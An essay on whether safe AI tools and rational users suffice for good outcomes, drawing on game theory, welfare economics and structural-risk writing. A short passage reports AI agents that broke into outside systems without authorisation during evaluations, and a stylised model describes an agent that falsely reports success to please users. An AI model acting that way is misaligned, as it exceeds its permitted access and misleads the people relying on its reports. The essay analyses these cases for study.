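# Is rational use of AI tools by governments, firms and individuals enough for good outcomes?

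## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools are computer systems that do work that once required human judgement. They write text and software, rank search results, assess applicants for jobs and loans, trade securities and support national defence. Governments, firms and individuals use them for their own purposes. According to the tool view, AI is an instrument whose effects depend on its reliability and its users' choices. According to the systemic view, outcomes also depend on incentives and interactions among users, which no single tool or user controls.

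The two views disagree about the claim that safe, reliable AI tools and rational use by governments, firms and individuals are enough for good outcomes (the sufficiency claim). Someone who rejects this claim can still want safe tools and rational users, and can think that they prevent a great deal of harm.

### The three premises

The sufficiency claim needs three premises, and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

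1. Reliability: the tools do what their users intend.
2. Rationality: the users choose rationally.
3. Aggregation: good choices by each add up to a good result for all.

The reliability premise concerns the link between a user and a tool. Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues what its user or developer intends. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, ask whose goals should count. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on other people, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

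Their examples show why the difference matters. Ted wants to screen résumés without racial bias, so he builds a program and leaves race out of its training data. Names, addresses and schools still reveal race, and the program makes biased decisions. The reliability premise fails because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The system does what he wanted, so his case doesn't count against the reliability premise. It counts against the aggregation premise, because the harm falls on people who never chose his system. Some researchers call such harm structural, to distinguish it from accidents and misuse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws a similar distinction, noting that an assistant can favour the user over society, for example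 by helping the user to dominate others.

The second premise uses "rational" in a narrow sense. An individually rational choice is the one that best serves the chooser's own goals, even foolish ones, given what the chooser knows and expects others to do. Wisdom is the further ability to judge which goals are worth having and to see where a series of choices leads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. It shows how rationality and wisdom differ. A medical device passes electric current through your body. Each day for ten years, you may turn it up by one setting, an increase too small to feel, and collect a thousand dollars. Turning it up looks rational every time, but after ten years the pain is so bad that you would give all your wealth to return to the first setting.

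Benevolence means treating other people's gains and losses as reasons for one's own choices. Rational users may have it or lack it, as a charity and a criminal gang can both choose rationally. Users also need not be selfish to cause each other problems. As the same entry notes, people who each pursue their goals rationally, whatever those goals are, may achieve less than if they had not. Taken literally, the sufficiency claim means that users who are merely competent at getting what they want will produce good outcomes. The claim would be easier to defend if it assumed wise and benevolent users, but it would then have little bearing on actual users.

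The aggregation premise holds in some situations and fails in others. De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, says that individual and collective interests mostly align in agreeing on common AI platforms but diverge in a competitive race to develop AI. Game theory, which studies how the choices of several parties combine to produce outcomes, is the tool for telling such cases apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that none of the parties may have intended those outcomes. Users of AI also change the conditions that other users face. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) presents the systemic view that each AI system optimises against an environment that other systems are changing at the same time, so more capable systems may make the problem worse. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the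 answer may differ between uses such as stock trading and homework.

### Three meanings of "good outcome"

A good outcome may mean an efficient one. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. In the strict sense, an outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible. Policy analysts often use a looser test and ask whether a change's total gains exceed its total losses.

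A good outcome may also mean a fair one, which depends on who gains and who loses. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the people who benefit from automation may be quite distinct from those it displaces. An AI system could produce total gains far larger than its total losses and still leave the displaced workers poorer for life.

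Safety for humanity's future means that people avoid catastrophes they could not recover from. A generation could use AI efficiently and share the proceeds fairly among its own members, yet still put its descendants at risk. Askell and her colleagues point out that future generations cannot penalise the companies that harm them.

The same use of AI can meet one of these standards and fail another, so evidence that markets use AI efficiently does not establish that the use is fair or safe. Korinek and Balwit describe social welfare functions, which are formulas that could in principle rank every outcome by weighing everyone's welfare. They think a complete ranking is unattainable in practice and settle for a partial one, in which some outcomes are clearly better than others but many pairs stay unranked.

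### Costs and benefits that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it and is not reflected in its price. Suppose a firm can use an AI system to send out automated sales messages. The use is worth 10 to the firm and costs it 6. It also does 7 worth of harm to other people, who lose time and stop trusting messages. The firm goes ahead because it gains 4, but society gets 10 − 6 − 7, a loss of 3. This loss occurs even though the system worked as intended and the firm judged its own interests correctly.

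If the firm had to bear the harm of 7 itself, say through a tax or a lawsuit, it would lose 3 overall and stop sending the messages. But an externality doesn't by itself make an action inefficient. If the harm were 3 instead of 7, there would be a total gain of 1, so sending the messages would be efficient. The recipients would still be worse off by 3, and whether the firm owes them anything is a question of fairness. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the neighbour's orchard.

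A public good is one that each person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from those who do not pay. National defence is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* shows how people can fail to provide such a good even when they all want it. Two neighbours, Bob and Sally, would each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100 without paying. Each therefore does better by leaving the other to pay, and they end up with no station, although both would have preferred to split the cost of one.

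Writers on AI have treated several things as public goods like the radio station. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that developers invest too little in safety, even when all of them recognise its value, because they can benefit from others' safety work without contributing. In the economic model of *Cognitive Debt* (2026), the public good is a population able to check what AI systems produce. A person who hands a task to AI takes into account their own loss of practice, but not the loss to others who rely on there being competent checkers.

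### Two developers, two games

Two AI developers, Ames and Birch, each have a new system nearly ready for sale. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to test its system thoroughly or ship it at once. The table shows what each earns under two sets of assumptions that differ in one number.

| What the developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3 each | 3 each |
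| One ships, the other tests | 4 for the one that ships, 0 for the other | 2 for the one that ships, 0 for the other |
| Both ship | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if Birch tests, Ames earns 4 by shipping and 3 by testing. If Birch ships, Ames earns 1 by shipping and 0 by testing. Shipping is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do. The same is true for Birch, so both ship and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had tested. The result is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. If Ames alone switched to testing, its earnings would fall from 1 to 0.

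Trust would not help Ames and Birch. Let *p* be Ames's estimate of the chance that Birch will test. Testing then earns Ames 3*p* on average, while shipping untested earns it 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Shipping untested is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so a promise from Birch to test would not change Ames's best choice, and Birch could gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 for shipping untested would help, because it would make testing the better choice whatever the other does. A prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement in the sense that some arrangement has to change the payoffs.

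Developers can also enforce testing without a government. If Ames and Birch meet again with every new product, each can punish the other in the next round for skipping tests. Askell and her colleagues note that a prisoner's dilemma repeated in this way may come to resemble an assurance game. Benevolence would work too. If each developer valued the other's earnings as much as its own, the totals would be 6 if both test, 4 if only one tests and 2 if neither does, so testing would be dominant.

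Suppose the payoff for shipping while the other developer tests falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers find out about the skipped tests and pay less. If Birch tests, Ames now earns 3 by testing and 2 by shipping, so it prefers to test. If Birch ships, Ames still prefers to ship. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both test and one in which both ship, and both developers prefer the first. Either developer would ship only if it feared that the other would not test.

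In this assurance game, if Birch tests with probability *p*, Ames earns 3*p* on average by testing and *p* + 1 by shipping, so Ames should test if it thinks Birch is more likely than not to test. A credible announcement from Birch or a look at its test schedule could be enough to convince Ames. The level of trust required depends on the payoffs and can be high. Philosophers often describe this kind of game as a stag hunt, in which two hunters together can catch a stag worth 4 to each, while either can alone catch a hare worth 3. A hunter should go after the stag only if at least 75 per cent sure that the other will too.

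Both games can produce a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all the parties end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People outside the game may still benefit. In Askell and colleagues' example, a price war is a collective action problem for the companies that fight it but mostly good for their customers. A failure to cooperate among AI developers is therefore not necessarily bad for society, but it is when competition leads them to cut back on something that outsiders need, such as testing.

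### Where the ideas come from

These ideas are older than the AI industry. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou treated the gap between private and social cost as a reason for governments to intervene. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first known prisoner's dilemma experiment at the RAND Corporation, in which two colleagues played the game a hundred times. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each can leave the effort to the others.

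The best-known example comes from Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the tragedy of the commons. Herdsmen who share a pasture each add cattle because the owner keeps all the income from an extra cow, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that an empty pasture would also be a waste. The aim is a sensible amount of grazing, and it may likewise be a sensible amount of AI use.

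Askell and her colleagues trace their definition of a collective action problem to Thomas Schelling, by way of the philosopher Jon Elster. Elster's version requires that each party do better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, which includes the prisoner's dilemma but excludes the assurance game. Askell and her colleagues loosen this condition to "given what we expect others will do", so their definition also covers cases where parties fail to cooperate only because they mistrust each other.

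Claims about AI often rely on these games, and the comparison is only as good as the payoffs it assumes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that it is an assurance game, which the paper calls a "trust dilemma", rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development is the dominant choice in every round, as defection is in a prisoner's dilemma. But a single round is not a dilemma, because two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. The dilemma appears over the whole race, where unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping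 that loss. Always playing unsafe is therefore worse for both players only if the risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

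## The case that safe tools and sensible use are enough

### Neutral tools and responsible users

The claim that safe tools and sensible use are enough draws on an old idea, that technology is neutral. A kitchen knife can chop onions or wound a neighbour, and the law holds the person who used it responsible. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this idea in a 2014 essay whose title begins with the slogan "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argued that values belong to people, and that nobody can point to where an object's values are supposed to be. Applied to AI, the idea suggests that governments need only punish misuse, hold developers liable for defects and leave the rest to users.

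The political theorist Langdon Winner argued against the view that technology is neutral in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His most famous example is Robert Moses, who ran New York's parks and roads for decades. According to Winner, Moses built the bridges over Long Island's parkways so low that buses could not pass under them, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beach at the other end. Winner also thought that some technologies require a particular form of authority. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command even in a democracy.

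Bernward Joerges replied in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the bridge story does not hold up. The authorities already banned buses from the parkways, and visitors could reach the beach by other roads. If a traffic rule kept the buses out, the exclusion was the work of people and the bridges were incidental, as someone who believes tools are neutral would expect.

Winner's less famous example, the mechanical tomato harvester, is a bigger problem for the sufficiency claim. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost over $50,000 and suited only large farms. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. He did not think anyone had plotted this. The harvester worked, and a farmer who could afford one was sensible to buy it. Pitt could still rightly say that people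 made all the decisions, but none of them did anything a court would punish. Someone can accept that the harvester was neutral and still doubt that sensible use of it was good for everyone in the tomato business.

### Tools instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential version of this argument for AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He distinguished tools from agents. Both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the answer and the reasons for it, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look again, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver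 would serve. Karnofsky thought that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, could probably run as a tool, since nearly all software at the time did.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, extended this picture from single programs to a whole economy. He started from the fact that AI systems perform tasks for people. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it and then develop new services on demand. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do anything people expect of AGI, without any single system that pursues its own goals. Customers could still buy agents, as one product among many. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from the same year, Drexler described his approach as "mostly descriptive,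 partly prescriptive".

Later proposals are more openly prescriptive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes that developers build a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but takes no actions. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes that governments limit the computing power used for any one model, so that developers build powerful tools but not autonomous general systems.

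None of these writers claims that safe tools and sensible users are enough. Karnofsky claimed that tools are safer than agents. When some people objected that developers would build agents anyway to win a race for power, he answered that the proper remedy was security measures to stop them. Aguirre's plan depends on law. Bengio and colleagues suggest that their system could also serve as a guardrail on other people's agents, which assumes that such agents will exist. Drexler, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, has likewise said of worries about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". Each proposal depends on more than users' good sense, because a user may sensibly prefer an agent.

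### The ordinary-problems view and the strong claim

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for calm. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it.

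The prediction rests on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them, each of which happens at its own pace. In slides on the essay, Narayanan notes a big gap between models and products, and says that people cannot tell whether a product is useful by testing the model it is built on. The announcement of his April 2025 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center states the conclusion that even transformative effects will unfold slowly. Slow change would give courts, regulators, schools and firms time to adapt.

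On this view, most problems with AI are ordinary ones that existing kinds of institution can handle. This is weaker than the claim that rational use is enough, because those institutions include regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor treat accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment as real risks and want public policy to make society more resilient to them. They also argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality and concentrated power matter more than the catastrophes that worry other writers, because these harms come from people and organisations using AI in their own interests. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement. Even if change is slow, rational use may not be enough, because harms can also grow slowly, as pollution from exhaust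 fumes did while cars spread over decades.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes much closer to the strong claim. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he describes AI as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", and says that most harmful uses of it are already crimes. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that more technology can solve any material problem. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, quote his description of AI as "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", and object that writers of this kind treat AI as a way to remove the flaws of human institutions. Yet Andreessen also relies on one such institution, the criminal law. He thinks governments should punish crimes, buy and use AI themselves, and otherwise leave firms and individuals alone.

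### The first welfare theorem

Economics offers this position a reason to think that free choices add up to a good result. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately published the modern proofs of the first welfare theorem. According to the theorem, self-interested trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome if markets are complete, everyone takes prices as given, no one's actions have external effects, and people always want a little more of something. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

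A short example illustrates the proof. Ana owns ten hours of computing time and Ben owns ten hours of expert checking. An hour of either sells for a dollar, and after trading, Ana and Ben each have five hours of computing time and five hours of checking. Could another division make Ana better off without making Ben worse off?

1. Ana's new bundle would have to cost more than $10, or she would have bought it already.
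2. Ben's would have to cost at least $10. If it cost less, he could have bought it, spent the change on something extra and been better off than he is.
3. The two bundles together would therefore cost more than $20. But there are only twenty hours to share, at a dollar each, so no such division exists.

The same reasoning applies to millions of people and goods, and to firms that maximise profit. Nobody has to be benevolent or know what anyone else wants. The argument is enough to support the aggregation premise if its conditions hold. For the use of AI, those conditions would mean the following.

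- Complete markets: people can trade everything they care about, including insurance against every future event. A translator could insure herself against a model that takes over her trade, and people not yet born could somehow bid for a safe world.
- Prices taken as given: no buyer or seller is big enough to move a price. Developers would compete until a service cost its users no more than it cost to supply. If a dominant developer instead charges 10 for a service that costs it 5, a customer who values the service at 8 goes without, and society loses a gain of 3.
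- No external effects: each person's use of AI affects other people only through prices. If Ana spends her computing time on flooding Ben's inbox, she could make him better off by using less of it, without any change in what he owns. Step 2 then fails, because it assumed that Ben's welfare depended only on his own bundle.

Economists often add that buyers must know what they are buying. A user who cannot tell an accurate model from a flattering one will not pay extra for accuracy.

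Actual markets for AI do not meet all these conditions. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe discusses general purpose technologies, such as steam power and computers, which feed into many kinds of production. He writes that the costs they impose on displaced groups are often hard to identify, and so hard to insure against or write contracts about. The theorem also covers only trade. Rival armies do not buy security from each other at a posted price, so the theorem gives no reason to expect their sensible choices to lead to a good outcome.

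A defender can reply that no market has ever met the conditions perfectly, and that many markets work well. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized the "nirvana approach" of comparing real markets with an ideal government instead of a real one. Private bargaining may also remove some external harms without government involvement. Demsetz's warning about remedies is fair, but a shortage of good remedies would not show that the market outcome was efficient. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, there are generally taxes or subsidies that would make everyone better off, even if the government knows no more than the traders do. How much a society loses without these measures depends on the sizes of the harms, which cannot be worked out from the theory.

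Even where all the conditions hold, the outcome may be unfair. If Ana owned all twenty hours and Ben owned none, that would also be efficient, because nobody could help Ben without taking something from Ana. According to the second welfare theorem, under some further conditions, a society can in principle reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. By this reasoning, a government that dislikes the results of AI should transfer money rather than interfere with how AI is used.

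Dafoe reports that economists overwhelmingly expect AI to create enough benefits to make everyone better off, and he agrees that everyone could gain if AI is deployed well and someone compensates the losers. Suppose AI brings the owners of firms $100 and costs their workers $60. The owners could pay the workers $60 and keep $40, but nothing in the market obliges them to. Technology over the past two centuries turned out well for workers overall. Dafoe says this was arguably because the new machines required workers' labour, and he warns that this may not continue.

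### Whether users weed out bad tools

Another argument is that users weed out bad tools themselves. People drop a tool that serves them badly and warn their friends, so it loses customers. If this works well, nobody needs a regulator to find the bad tools. Whether competition also leads developers to invest in safety is a separate question.

Lewis-Sandy (2026) models the users' side mathematically in *The Two Genie Game*. A village has two genies, which stand for two AI agents. Westly wants approval, so it always claims to have granted the wish and does whatever leaves the wisher feeling satisfied. Eastly tries to minimise harm, so it asks questions, suggests changes and sometimes refuses. Each wish brings the wisher a private benefit and may harm other villagers. The villagers gossip about their wishes, and occasionally one compares genies with a neighbour and may switch to the one that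 seems better.

Let *X* be the share of villagers who use Eastly. With the symbols simplified, Eastly's advantage in the eyes of an average villager is:

advantage(*X*) = *u* + *W* − [*M* − *m*(*X*)] − [*A* − *a*(*X*)]

Here *u* is how much more useful Eastly is than Westly to its user, which is normally negative because Eastly is slow and sometimes refuses. *W* is the harm that Eastly spares the village, multiplied by how much villagers care about harm to others. *M* is how much Westly overstates its success, and *m*(*X*) is the part that gossip has corrected. *A* is how much newcomers underrate Eastly, and *a*(*X*) is the part that experience has corrected. Both corrections grow as more villagers use Eastly.

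In one of Lewis-Sandy's settings, *u* is −0.1, *W* and *M* are 1, *A* is 0.3, and gossip can correct at most 0.8 of Westly's overstatement. Eastly's advantage is −0.1 + 1 − 1 − 0.3, or −0.4, when nobody uses it, and −0.1 + 1 − 0.2, or 0.7, after as much correction as possible. The village has a tipping point between these two cases. If fewer villagers use Eastly, the village tends to drift back to Westly, and if more do, Eastly very probably takes over. Users can therefore drive out a harmful tool like Westly even though it is slightly more useful to each of them.

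Corrections cannot exceed the errors they correct, so neither bracket in the equation can be negative, and Eastly's advantage can be positive only if *u* + *W* is positive. When Eastly is less useful to its own user than Westly, its success therefore requires a positive *W*, meaning that villagers care about harm to their neighbours. Perfectly informed but selfish villagers would stay with Westly. The sufficiency claim assumes only that users choose rationally, but in this model rationality alone does not stop people from using a tool that is good for them and bad for everyone else.

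For Eastly to win, the correction of Westly's overstatement must also be much stronger than the initial prejudice against Eastly. If the two are equal, Eastly wins in only a very narrow range of villages. The village must also make the change before it exhausts a shared stock of resources, which might be money, attention or trust. This limits the village's size, which Lewis-Sandy measures by the number of villagers with independent information. The limit rises only with the logarithm of the resources, because the chance that the first few users of Eastly win over the village falls exponentially with its size. There is also a minimum size. If the tipping point is 40 per cent, the size must exceed 1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.4), or 10, for the odds to favour Eastly.

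Adopting Eastly may not make the village better off. Eastly scores harms under four headings (greed, ego, aggression and deceit), and its weights may differ from the villagers' own. Suppose the villagers tell Eastly they value honesty above all, so it gives deceit a weight of 1 and greed a weight of 0, but they actually care about both equally, at 0.5 each. Compared with Westly, Eastly reduces the harm from deceit by 2 and increases the harm from greed by 3. Total harm then falls by 2 under Eastly's weights but rises by 0.5 under the villagers' actual weights.

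If such an Eastly is no more useful to its users than Westly, few people adopt it and the failure is easy to see. An Eastly that is far more useful to its users, by about 0.8 on the scale above, is dangerous because the whole village can adopt it, and it can pass its own audit yet leave the village worse off. Villagers then have no other genie to compare it with, so they stop the gossip that led them to switch, and nothing in the model reverses the mistake. Even with the right weights, adoption can lock in harms that appear only after everyone has switched.

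The model is a thought experiment with equations and contains no data about real customers. Lewis-Sandy describes Westly as an extreme case that isolates one fault, and real AI products are designed with other aims besides approval. Villagers in the model also learn as much from a neighbour who has just switched to Eastly as from one with long experience. But the model's two main lessons do not seem to depend on these details. Users are good at getting rid of harms that they feel, hear about or care about, and they need an alternative to switch to.

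### Whether AI remains a tool

With Karnofsky's tools, a person decides whether to act on the program's answer. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will remove that person, first because human approval is slow. If approval takes up half the time of each decision in a trading firm, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's pace. A rival that drops the approval step has no such limit. As programs improve, keeping the human step puts a firm at a growing disadvantage.

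People may also stop being useful for checking a tool's work. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including clicks on the wrong square. Drivers who follow satellite navigation lose the ability to judge its directions. The more users trust a tool, the less they check it, and a tool's summary of its own plan may omit the most important drawback.

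Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. An agent can do whatever a tool does, because it can choose to only report its answer. It can also run experiments, pick better data or look things up when that helps. Gwern grants that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The two designs can also be combined in a product that acts but relies on a large model, trained only to predict, for most of its thinking. This weakens the claim that tools must be less intelligent, although people who buy such a product are still buying an agent.

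Gwern accepts that law, fear of rare disasters and unusual local conditions can slow the change, but the pressure remains. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that a policy of restricting agents while promoting tools would stop people from building agents.

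An agent can still be a tool if it reliably stays within the limits its user sets. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during evaluations, without authorisation. These cases are evidence that agents are not yet reliable in this way, though someone who thinks safe tools and sensible use are enough can reply that this calls for better engineering. That reply works less well against the competitive pressure Gwern describes. Each firm that drops its human checker may be acting rationally, given what its rivals do, but Karnofsky's safeguard is gradually lost as more firms do so.

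A tool can also cause trouble while remaining a tool. Google Maps only displays routes, but many drivers follow them, and their decisions change the traffic it predicts. Gwern connects this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer because each driver takes the route that is quickest for them. People regularly accuse navigation apps of worsening traffic in this way, especially in Los Angeles. If they are right, drivers who each sensibly take the quickest route available all get home later than they would have without the app.

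## Harm without a faulty tool or a culpable user

If navigation apps do worsen traffic in Los Angeles, the cause would not be a broken product that could be recalled or a reckless driver who could be fined. The systemic view is largely a proposal about where else to look for the cause.

### The last step and the steps before it

Writers on the dangers of AI used to divide them mainly into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses the system unethically, for example to fake a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when the system misbehaved or a person misused it. People then tend to think of remedies for that step alone, such as more robust software, tighter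 access or punishment.

Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI, rather than from one user's malice or one system's failure. Analyzing it means asking what made the last step before the harm likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

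They describe an influence that runs both ways. AI can change people's incentives, and existing incentives can change how people build AI.

### Railway timetables and a test car

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War to illustrate how technology changes incentives. In 1914 the European armies relied on railways to reach the front. Their train schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited risked meeting an enemy already in place. On this account the trains ran as planned and nobody misused them, yet they helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war.

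A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known version of this account in *War by Timetable* (1969), but historians dispute it. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that the statesmen of 1914 understood what mobilisation meant and didn't lose control of events to their generals' plans. If he is right, they chose the war knowingly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge the debate and use the railways only as an illustration, so the case shows how such a mechanism could work but doesn't establish that it caused the war.

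Their examples for AI have the same form. If AI gives large firms a growing cost advantage, a few may come to dominate their markets. If it makes personal data cheaper to collect and sell, people may lose privacy. They also suggest that AI could make nuclear war more likely by helping states find each other's missiles, but say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. In all these cases the tools work and their users have sensible reasons for using them, so any harm counts directly against the aggregation premise, the idea that individually good choices add up to a good result for everyone.

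Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the opposite influence with a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that braking off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. In its final report, published after Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, the US National Transportation Safety Board added that the operator in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone.

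A car with its emergency braking turned off is not a safe tool, so someone who thinks safe tools and rational use are enough can fairly reply that the crash shows only what happens when a tool is unsafe. But they are then assuming that developers will supply safe tools, and Uber's engineers had good career reasons to make the car less safe.

### Would one better agent have helped?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument suggests that a risk has largely structural causes if it would stay much the same even if any one agent behaved better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, adopts a version of this test. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment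 or one system's safety controls.

One of their examples of a mistake by an AI system illustrates an accident. An AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. An engineer could have prevented this by giving the agent the maintenance records. For misuse, they describe a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The attack would not have happened if the hacker had decided against it.

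As an example of structural harm, suppose that AI makes it cheap for shops to build detailed profiles of their customers, and that shops with these profiles can undercut the others. One owner finds the practice distasteful and stops. Her competitors carry on, and they also profile the customers who leave her for lower prices, so her decision barely slows the loss of privacy.

The number of agents affects the result of the test. Suppose ten hikers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of setting off an avalanche this winter. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If one hiker stays home, it falls only to 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. If the park instead moves the path to a gentler slope and halves each hiker's chance, the chance of at least one avalanche falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

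Misuse can look like this too. Reforming one hacker prevents his attack, but if there are thousands of others, it hardly changes the risk that someone will attack. People applying the test therefore need to specify whether they are asking about one event or a general level of risk. A watchful operator might well have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, but engineers would still have been under pressure to make their test cars look good.

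Whether a single agent could greatly reduce a risk also depends on who counts as an agent. A national legislature could greatly reduce the risk from customer profiling by banning it in every shop at once, which no shopkeeper can do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle to such measures within a country is usually regulators' lack of resources and competence. Such measures are harder to take between countries because no legitimate authority governs all of them.

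### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Safety engineers have found a related problem inside single machines. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, whereas safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how the parts interact.

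One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

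Leveson's systems include operators, managers and regulators as well as machines, so her point extends to organisations that use AI. Testing each tool on its own can show that it does its job, but may miss what happens when many people use such tools at once. Failures of this kind are harder to fix in a society than in a spacecraft. NASA's engineers could rewrite the lander's requirements for the next mission, but nobody writes the requirements for a whole market, and its members have their own goals and will look for ways around a new rule.

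### Three perspectives on advanced AI

How much the structural causes matter depends partly on what advanced AI will be like. In 2020 Dafoe described three perspectives on this and argued that each directs attention to different people and problems.

From the superintelligence perspective, the main danger is one or a few AI agents with abilities far beyond those of people, so the most important task is to keep such agents safe and aligned. It makes sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build them, and to help those groups have the best safety expertise and organisation. On this view, the reliability premise is the main worry, although a race between the groups could still lead them to neglect safety.

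In the ecology perspective, AI is a large and varied population of systems rather than a single agent. Some of these systems resemble agents, while others are more like services or companies, as in Drexler's economy of AI services. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a harsher version, in which competing machine minds displace human workers without any one machine taking over. Under this perspective, researchers need to study how systems and their users affect each other, because systems that are individually safe may still produce bad outcomes together.

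In the general purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power, electricity or computers. Even ordinary AI systems could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheap or shift military power. Dafoe compares these effects with those of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving tank warfare, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to attribute any of these to one negligent or malicious person. This perspective implies a larger role for economists, historians and existing institutions, and attention to many possible problems instead of a few laboratories.

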